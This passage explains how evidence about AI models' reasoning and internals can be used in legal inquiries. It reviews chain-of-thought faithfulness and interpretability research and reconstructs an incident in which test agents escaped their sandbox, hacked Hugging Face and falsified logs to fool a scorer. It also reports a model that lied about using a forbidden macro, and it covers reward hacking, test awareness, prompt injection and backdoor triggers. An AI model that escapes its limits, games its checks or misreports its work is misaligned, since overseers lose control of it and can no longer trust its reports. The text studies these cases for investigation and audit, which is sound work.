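A model's written reasoning may have little effect on its answer, even when the record of that reasoning is complete. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct chains of thought, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so its written reasoning mattered more on tasks where it was normally less accurate.

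The kind of error might have explained this, because Jia and Mu changed numbers or operators in the mathematics but changed statements in the other tasks. But when they planted only numerical errors, the rate still rose about sixteenfold between the school mathematics and a harder arithmetic task. The effect was weaker in a model trained specifically for reasoning, which recovered from the errors more often.

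*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that small models' answers were often set before the models wrote any reasoning. A simple classifier could predict the final yes or no from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, scoring above 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did worse on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most. If scoring a bookkeeper's application is easy for the model, the chain of thought in the firm's log may therefore have played almost no part in the score.

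Cox and colleagues also altered models' activations to push them towards the opposite answer. Some models then supplied false facts to support it. One justified a wrong answer about sport by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A model could similarly give a sensible-looking reason for a low score when something else caused the score.

It is also hard to tell from the text which steps affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted models 50 times from each point in their solutions to mathematics problems and measured how often they reached the same final answer. In one solution, the model wrote two sentences about a possible error that look equally important. The first, which said the error might be in the problem setup, had no effect on the probability of that answer. After the second, which said it might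 be in the coordinates of a point, the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

Language models picked out the influential steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what the data allowed. Du and colleagues did not test human readers, but a lawyer who quotes the most striking sentence from a chain of thought should not assume that it decided the outcome.

### The case for using incomplete reasoning

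Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text cannot describe everything a large network computes, so it may omit a hint and still describe other parts of the process correctly. Alternative tests showed that, for some models, more than half of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test influenced the answer or matched what the model had learned.

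They also ran the same questions many times. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought would mention it was close to 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for two other models. When the hint was in hidden data or visual marks, more attempts made little difference. So a model sometimes omits an influence by chance, but some influences rarely appear even after many attempts.

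The 90% figure needs careful interpretation because it could be this high even if most chains of thought don't mention the hint. If each has a 15% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93%. An investigator can use repeated runs to find influences worth testing, but the bookkeeper's rejection came from one run, and its reasoning may well have omitted what influenced the decision.

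The case for reading a model's reasoning is stronger when the model cannot do the task without it. If the model has to write out intermediate steps to reach an answer, it cannot have decided on the answer first and added the steps afterwards. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and their experiments supported it. Young also cites METR's view that a chain of thought can be informative even when it is unfaithful.

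Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found a limit to the argument. They gave Qwen3-8B difficult thyroid diagnoses and kept cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning. They then removed one fact about the patient and compared the results over as many as 2,000 runs with and without it. If the model gives the correct diagnosis with probability p₁ when the fact is present and p₀ when it is absent, the fact influenced at least

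(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct diagnoses. For the patient's sex this minimum was 19% on average, and for an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, it was 24%. The reasoning almost never gave either fact as a factor.

The model may have needed the text for other parts of the problem, while the patient's sex slightly shifted many steps without requiring a step of its own. Bürger and colleagues expect models to disclose a factor reliably when it requires a long run of reasoning, but they have not yet tested this. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, so bigger ones may behave differently. When screening job applications, a model might need to write out a calculation of someone's years of experience, but it could mark the person down for a surname or a career gap without mentioning either. Researchers have found hiring bias that the stated reasoning omits.

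Training may reduce such omissions. Jia and colleagues limited how much a model could learn to go straight from prompt to answer, which made its use of shortcuts more visible in the reasoning. Other researchers train models to predict their own behaviour. An investigator still needs evidence that such training worked on the model in dispute.

Even when a model's reasoning is informative, the reader must be competent to assess it. Li and colleagues used three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of software vulnerabilities. The graders received the code, the tested model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer. For one of the tested models, they gave the right grade in 42% of cases, while always choosing the most common grade would have been right in 53%. In one case, all three graders accepted a coherent account of a memory error that could not happen, while two human experts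 rejected it.

### Rules for using stated reasons as evidence

An investigator should first secure the original chain of thought along with the other records of the request. The table shows what each kind of text can contribute in the bookkeeper's case.

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The original reasoning gives the gap as a reason | The gap is a strong candidate for a counterfactual test | Whether it changed the score |
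| The model gives the gap as a reason when someone asks later | The gap may be worth testing | Whether the reply came from the question |
| The original reasoning does not mention the gap | Very little | Whether the gap affected the score |
| Only a summary or the visible answer survives | What users could read | What the original reasoning contained |

An admission in the model's original reasoning is stronger evidence than one prompted later, because the model wrote it before giving the score and without a leading question. It still needs a counterfactual test. If removing the gap it mentions leaves the scores unchanged, the admission was probably wrong about the cause.

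If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a factor, how strongly that suggests the factor had no effect depends on how often the model discloses real influences. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the gap lowered the score, and the model mentions gaps in 10% of cases where they have no effect. If it discloses 25% of real influences, the absence of a mention reduces the probability only to 45%, while a mention raises it to 71%. If it discloses 90%, the absence of a mention reduces the probability to 10%, and a mention raises it to 90%. An investigator will seldom know the disclosure rate for the particular model, prompt and factor, so a company should not be able to rebut an allegation merely by showing that its model's reasoning never mentioned the gap.

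A counterfactual test does not fully settle a single case either. In the earlier example, the bookkeeper's application failed in 88% of runs with the gap and 55% without it. By the formula Bürger and colleagues use, the gap influenced at least (0.88 − 0.55) / 0.88, or 37.5%, of the failures. These runs cannot show whether the gap influenced her actual rejection.

An expert's report should therefore state which connections the evidence supports. Li and colleagues propose listing each step from the model's computation to its reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and from both texts to the reader's judgement. They would mark each step as supported, unsupported or assumed. A tribunal could then see, for example, that an expert had shown that the gap lowers scores but had only assumed that the model's written reasons explain how it does so.

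A model's stated reasons can also be evidence of what a firm knew or could have known, even if they don't reflect how the model reached its answer. If a firm's logs contained hundreds of chains of thought describing applicants with career gaps as unreliable, a careful firm would have tested whether the model penalized career gaps. A firm that didn't test could not excuse itself by arguing that chains of thought are often wrong about what caused the model's answer.

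## Looking inside the model for the cause of an output

A model's written reasoning may omit what lowered the bookkeeper's score, but an expert with access to the weights could look for the cause in the model's computation. The main methods produce very different kinds of results, which are easiest to compare on a short prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had only learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

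### Scores for the words in the prompt

Input attribution gives each word in the prompt a number for its contribution to the output. One method is to remove the word and measure how far the model's score for "Austin" falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that this score is 10 when the prompt contains both "capital" and "Dallas", 4 with only "Dallas", 1 with only "capital" and 0 with neither. Removing "Dallas" lowers the score by 9 points, and removing "capital" lowers it by 6. These drops total 15, more than the full score of 10, because both include the effect that the words have only in combination.

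Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, avoids this double counting. It moves in small steps from a baseline x₀, such as a blank input, to the real input x, and adds up the effect of each part i along the way:

A_i = (x_i − x₀,i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂x_i dα.

For a smooth function f, the contributions from Integrated Gradients add up to f(x) − f(x₀). If the joint effect in the example is a simple product, the method splits it equally and gives "Dallas" 6.5 points and "capital" 3.5. Both sets of numbers are correct, but removal measures what the model would do if a word were missing, while Integrated Gradients divides the total among the words.

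How much a word appears to contribute also depends on the baseline. "Dallas" contributes a lot compared with a blank, but almost nothing compared with "Houston", since Houston is also in Texas. The explanation also changes with the alternative answer considered. "Dallas" explains why the model answered Austin rather than Sacramento, while "capital" explains why it answered Austin rather than another Texan city.

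Methods that people treat as interchangeable often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Some methods also have built-in biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that a simple gradient method strongly favoured the start of the text.

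A disagreement between two methods may not be real, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both explain the same output, use the same units of text and baseline, and approximate their scores accurately enough. In a dispute, a company could try several methods and present the one that gives the career gap the lowest score. An expert should therefore choose the method and baseline before seeing any results.

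Generated text creates a further problem, because each word the model writes becomes an input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied Integrated Gradients to a model's answers to 120 questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. But the question also influenced those earlier words, and its 25% share leaves out that indirect influence. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the question hardly mattered. If a model writes a paragraph about the bookkeeper and then "41", the paragraph may receive most of the attribution for the number even though the career gap shaped the paragraph.

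Attribution works only some of the time on realistic failures. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures by small models on four benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the output. They found a clear pair in only 17% to 41% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and attribution gave useful information about just some of those cases.

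Even a reliable score for "Dallas" would not answer Lindsey and colleagues' question, because "Texas" does not appear in the prompt and so cannot receive a score.

### Features and descriptions of activations

A sparse autoencoder can reveal concepts that the prompt does not name. It is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations h as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

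h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_n d_n, with nearly all the a's equal to zero.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once, which can separate concepts that share the same units. Researchers call each direction a feature. For the Dallas prompt, the active features might include "Texas", "state capitals" and "Dallas".

A person or another model labels each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and naming what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can predict when a feature is active without capturing what it does. One of the Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found responds to text about law and government in Texas, a topic that had little to do with the answer "Austin". A feature labelled "career gap" might respond to any missing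 date.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes activations in English instead of using the dictionary. The method adapts two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the difference between the original activation and the reconstruction. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activations. A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about an activation, such as whether the text is about Texas.

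For the Dallas prompt, a natural language autoencoder might return "a factual sentence about Texas, probably continuing with Austin". This description is easy to read, but Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining its role. The word "Texas" would help the second copy rebuild the activation even if the model then got from Dallas to Austin directly, without using Texas.

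Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions also had a substantial rate of false claims about the text the model was reading. Broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A reader can check these claims against the text, but has no comparable record for checking claims about the model's reasoning. Generating descriptions for every token also takes too much computation for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so an investigator has to choose passages.

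Better training may reduce the invented details in these descriptions. According to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), the usual training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details, which accumulate more slowly with a different training signal. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the descriptions more accurate by drawing on more of the model's layers and rewarding true claims. But the improved version was no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. This is a serious weakness for an inquiry, because it needs to know what caused the output.

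### Tracing a pathway and changing it

Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's steps from "Dallas" to "Austin" with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others. Their companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces the method, which replaces parts of the original model with more interpretable components. This "replacement model" had 30 million features.

The graph showed two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In one, "Dallas" activated Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The other was direct. The model therefore seemed both to reason in two steps and to use a learned association.

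Because the graph described the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by altering activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the model answered "Sacramento".

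This is much stronger evidence than a label or description, because the explanation predicted a specific change in the original model's output and could have been wrong. Šekrst and Geld treat it as the best available standard, but note that the altered features still come from the replacement model.

| Method | Possible result for the Dallas prompt | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | A high score for "Dallas" | The steps between Dallas and Austin |
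| Sparse autoencoder | An active feature labelled "Texas" | Whether the model used it |
| Natural language autoencoder | A description that mentions Texas | Whether the description is true and whether Texas affected the answer |
| Attribution graph | A route from Dallas through Texas to Austin | Whether the original model follows it |
| Altering activations | "Sacramento" after the swap | How much other routes contribute, and what happens on other prompts |

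The Dallas case is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. They warned against overstating how ready the method is for safety audits, because it would very likely miss important computations.

### Whether the tools help an investigator

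*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tools help someone who does not know what to look for. It released 56 versions of a model. Each was trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained not to admit it.

An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

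With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another language model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text rather than as a chat. Without that help, the technique did no better than ordinary access.

White-box tools helped only on some models. Five such tools averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for ordinary access, on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

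In one successful case, the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. With ordinary access, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features related to AI governance, asked the model about policy, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. Activation oracles reached 14, and two black-box tools reached 15.

Tools that surfaced useful evidence did not always help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". Sometimes the investigator barely used a tool. For example, it never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Other tools distracted it. One altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. With that tool, overall success fell to 22.3%.

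The investigator also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A human expert given a long list of mostly irrelevant features could make the same mistake.

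Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the tools. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, since narrow training leaves distinctive traces in the activations. Even a successful run produced up to nine wrong guesses. *AuditBench* therefore measures how well tools generate leads, and a tribunal would still need someone to test those leads.

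### Predicting what an edit will change

Behaviour that nobody planted is a harder test, because researchers do not know its cause in advance. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system called CHIVE to find such behaviour and establish what drives it:

1. Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
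2. Have another model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments, measuring after each edit how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The model's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. This kind of error appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", leaving the calculation unchanged, it appeared in 1 of 30. The model had relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic. Other names that suggested a range also triggered the error, while neutral names suppressed it.

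Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test three tools that read activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. They showed a predictor model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. The predictor was given either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of the tools. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

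| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second target model and with different numbers of tool calls and tokens.

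The predictors used what the tools returned, and sometimes it helped. In one case, the descriptions showed that Gemma had memorised an explanation for a piece of code, so changing the surrounding text would make no difference. In another case, Gemma had copied the name "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool, but the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that the default was irrelevant.

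The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three. In the Dallas example, the equivalent would be a description that mentions both Texas and Austin but not whether one led to the other.

Training the models to predict their own behaviour worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on tens of thousands of edits and their measured results. Both then predicted the effects of new edits much better than before, including for prompts from a different source and questions with planted hints. They predicted almost as well as Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations.

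When the researchers trained a different model on the same data about the target, it predicted the target's behaviour just as well, so the result does not show that the models had learned to observe their own computation. In a test of whether a user's stated opinion had swayed its answer, the larger trained model recognised only 11% of the real cases, though it raised no false alarms. Training models to write open-ended explanations instead gave mixed results, because the models sometimes confidently described effects that did not occur.

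CHIVE's negative result has limits. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This ruled out interventions, the most convincing kind of evidence in the Dallas case. The test also covered only frequent behaviours that a clear edit to the prompt could change. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to predict the result of an edit they can make themselves. They see the test as a stand-in for harder questions that cannot be checked this way, and poor results on it are a bad sign for those questions.

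The experiments may be more useful to an inquiry than the tools. A complete CHIVE investigation cost about $2, excluding the cost of running the target model. If the screening firm's model is still available, an expert should edit the prompt before paying for anything more elaborate.

### What interpretability has found in real audits

Reading a model's activations is most convincing when it leads to evidence that others can check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written in English. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of the other language long before it replied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data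 and found such examples. A tribunal could read these examples without trusting the autoencoder.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this.

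Descriptions have also revealed things that a model did not write down. During a task that prohibited macros (stored sequences of commands), Claude Mythos Preview used one and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's text never mentioned. In ten of 16 safety and capability tests, descriptions indicated more than 5% of the time that Opus 4.6 had recognised it was being tested. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

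Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations differs between tests and real use, but they do not accept that the difference is a belief. It could be a response to artificial wording or to a benchmark's format. The same doubt applies to the grader. A tribunal should hesitate before treating such a description as evidence of what the model "thought". Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses that word in its subtitle.

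Interpretability has also helped uncover a hidden objective. In 2025, three of four teams of human auditors discovered that a model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. An automated auditor using a natural language autoencoder later identified the same objective without access to the training data, which earlier automated audits had needed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the auditor. It also had to read the right layer, because descriptions from a later layer did not mention the flaws in the scoring system.

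Karvonen and colleagues question how much these tools help to find a hypothesis. They gave older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work and asked for possible causes. For each behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The descriptions came from people who already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an investigator could often start with a short list of guesses and use the resource-intensive tools only to choose between them.

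Most of this work, including the negative results, comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. Outsiders cannot repeat the studies of Claude without access to its weights, but they can use the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for several open models.

### What such evidence can prove in an inquiry

Legal decisions require different amounts of proof. A credible lead may be enough for a court to order disclosure, a civil claimant usually has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

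Attribution scores, feature labels and descriptions of activations can provide credible leads. If descriptions of the model's activations repeatedly mentioned unreliability as it processed the text about the bookkeeper's career gap, it would be reasonable to demand the screening firm's test results. But CHIVE's results give little reason to treat those descriptions as proof that the gap lowered her score.

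Altering the model's activations can help show that a factor more likely than not caused the output, if the expert also tests edits to the prompt. In the earlier example, filling the gap with a job raised the pass rate from 12% to 45%, but it also added experience. The firm could argue that the model had responded to the missing experience, which may be a legitimate consideration.

An expert could separate the two explanations by finding features that respond to gaps but not to length of experience, recording a prediction, and then suppressing those features in the original model. The expert would also suppress unrelated features by the same amount as a control. If the pass rate rose close to 45% only when the gap features were suppressed, the firm's explanation would become much less plausible. Researchers have made similar internal edits to reduce hiring bias. The expert should report every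 attempt, including failures, because a search through millions of features can produce a convincing result by chance.

This would still be evidence about how the model tends to treat such an application. It would not prove beyond reasonable doubt what caused a particular rejection, or show whether anyone at the firm intended or foresaw the effect.

A chain of thought that does not mention the gap is weak evidence in the company's favour, and so is a search inside the model that finds nothing, if the method misses many real effects. A developer that reports no sign of bias inside its model should therefore also report how often the same method finds biases that researchers have planted.

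## Reconstructing a security failure

In a security failure, unlike in the scoring of the bookkeeper's application, a model does something outside its job, such as sending private files to a stranger or breaking into another company's computers. This can happen when the model works as an agent, meaning that software lets it run commands, open web pages and use other tools over many steps. An investigator may then have to reconstruct thousands of actions while engineers are still repairing the damage.

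### Records to secure first

Suppose the screening firm's model emails the bookkeeper's application to an address that nobody at the firm recognises. The firm will want to wipe the affected machines and restart the service, which could destroy the evidence. An investigator should first secure the following records.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, in a form that someone can still run | Whether the behaviour recurs, and whether other versions share it |
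| The system prompt, the task and every document the model read | Which instructions reached the model, and from whom |
| Settings, including safeguards, permissions and network access | What the deployer allowed |
| Logs of tool use, with times | What the model did, and to whom |
| The original chain of thought | Which reasons the model wrote down before it acted |
| Monitoring alerts, staff messages and decisions | Who knew what, and when |

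A product name is not enough to identify the model. OpenAI was still finding and shutting down versions of the responsible model eight days after its first public statement about one of the incidents below.

Logs are most reliable when the agent cannot write to them. The investigator should also ask outside companies for their records, in this case the email provider, since neither the agent nor the screening firm can easily alter those.

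### One harm, several possible sources

The model may have leaked the bookkeeper's application because it had learned in training to send files wherever this helped it finish a task. Another applicant could also have caused the leak through prompt injection, by hiding an instruction in a CV that told the model to forward every application to a certain address. This works because the model receives the firm's instructions and the applicant's document as one sequence of tokens, and may treat text in the document as a command. Or the firm may have configured the service to let the model email anyone, when it only needed to contact employers.

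An investigator can replay the request and change one condition at a time. If the leak stops when the suspicious CV is removed, the hidden instruction in the CV contributed. If another version of the model ignores that instruction, training probably contributed. If a limit on email addresses blocks the message, the configuration contributed. All three results are possible at once, because the leak may have needed all three conditions. In that case, an investigator cannot tell from the replays alone who should answer for the leak, because that depends on which condition each company could have foreseen and controlled.

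Tests before release may not reveal the problem. A model can have a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it misbehave when it otherwise acts normally. Someone could plant one by adding examples to the training data. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, and an auditor who tried a million a second would need almost 200,000 years to get through them. The 3/n bound on failure rates does not help against an attacker who knows the trigger.

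Finding the trigger is much easier after an incident if the firm kept the full input, because the trigger is probably somewhere in it. The investigator can remove one passage after another until the behaviour stops.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models' hacking ability with ExploitGym. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers. The other was a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Instead, agents left messages for one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

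The timeline draws on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal OpenAI team sees some unauthorised access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | An alert reports agents scanning OpenAI's research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
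| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service | Responders start rebuilding it, but their leaders do not grasp the significance of the messages |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests; agents reach the internet again | No alert until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public | It knows that an AI agent was responsible, but not which model |
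| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop ExploitGym | OpenAI sees no link with Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Everyone knows which company's models were involved |

The agents obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

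### What each company knew

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were the attackers.

The two companies had to compare records to find that out. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in the agents' files while responding to its own incident. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had held part of the evidence for days. Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the attack to law enforcement.

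OpenAI's earlier knowledge is harder to judge. By 5 July, its responders knew that agents in the same test had seized control of an internal service, and on 27 June others had noticed that agents were using the service to exchange messages. OpenAI says the leaders of its incident response did not know about the message board or its importance. That may be true, but it is a weak defence for the company as a whole if its staff had the information and nobody passed it on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

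OpenAI also states that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It designed this monitoring with the incident in mind, so detecting the same incident is not a demanding test. An alert also has to lead to action. The people who received the 27 June alert investigated it and found the right cause, but let the test continue. In its new rules, OpenAI addresses this by telling staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

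### Why commercial models would not read the logs

Hugging Face wanted language models to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a victim investigating an attack from somebody preparing one.

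The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. This also kept the attackers' data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. The providers' filters had worked as intended, and a filter that accepted anyone's claim to be an investigator would do little. A better solution is to approve investigators in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the incident, but an organisation that has just discovered an attack cannot wait for approval.

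### Two reports on one day

OpenAI also supported an outside investigation of the agents' conduct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

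OpenAI's report covers the sequence of events, the damage, the response, possible causes in training and planned remedies. It does not explain the most important human decisions, such as why staff thought on 27 June that the test could safely continue. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objects that the report quotes almost no reasoning from the models or OpenAI's employees.

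METR's report includes much of the models' reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. But OpenAI limited the investigation's scope to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its remedies. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check it.

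OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The amount of material may be a bigger limitation, because the three researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

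The month before, METR had said that a full investigation should let outside researchers run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. At OpenAI, METR could question staff and read transcripts, but it could not query the research model, and the training runs were out of scope.

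### When the record itself is false

METR found that about 7% of the transcripts misreported the result of at least one command. Agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to disguise what they had done. All the false entries METR saw were small, obvious trials of the technique.

OpenAI maintains that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. That could be correct even if an agent had falsified a result, because the logging system could have stored the false result accurately. Investigators therefore cannot assume that an intact log is true. Hugging Face's separate record of the attack is valuable because they can compare it with OpenAI's logs where the two cover the same events.

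### Why the agents attacked

Server logs can show that an agent downloaded a file, but not why. OpenAI (2026) explained the attack in its 21 July statement as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, and its August report gives much the same account. But METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

METR's explanation fits the order of events better. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to generate a correct answer for any task. They thought the scorer would notice if they used it, so they had a reason to study the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, adds in a short summary of the investigation that some agents did want solutions to particular tasks. The difference between the two explanations matters in practice because hiding the solutions more securely would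 not have removed the motive that METR considers most important.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. These correspond to the three sources in the example of the leaked application, except that the text that misled the agents came from other agents rather than an outside attacker.

To examine the role of training, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from earlier runs. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, but it found a way to copy the hidden original and received a reward. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model.

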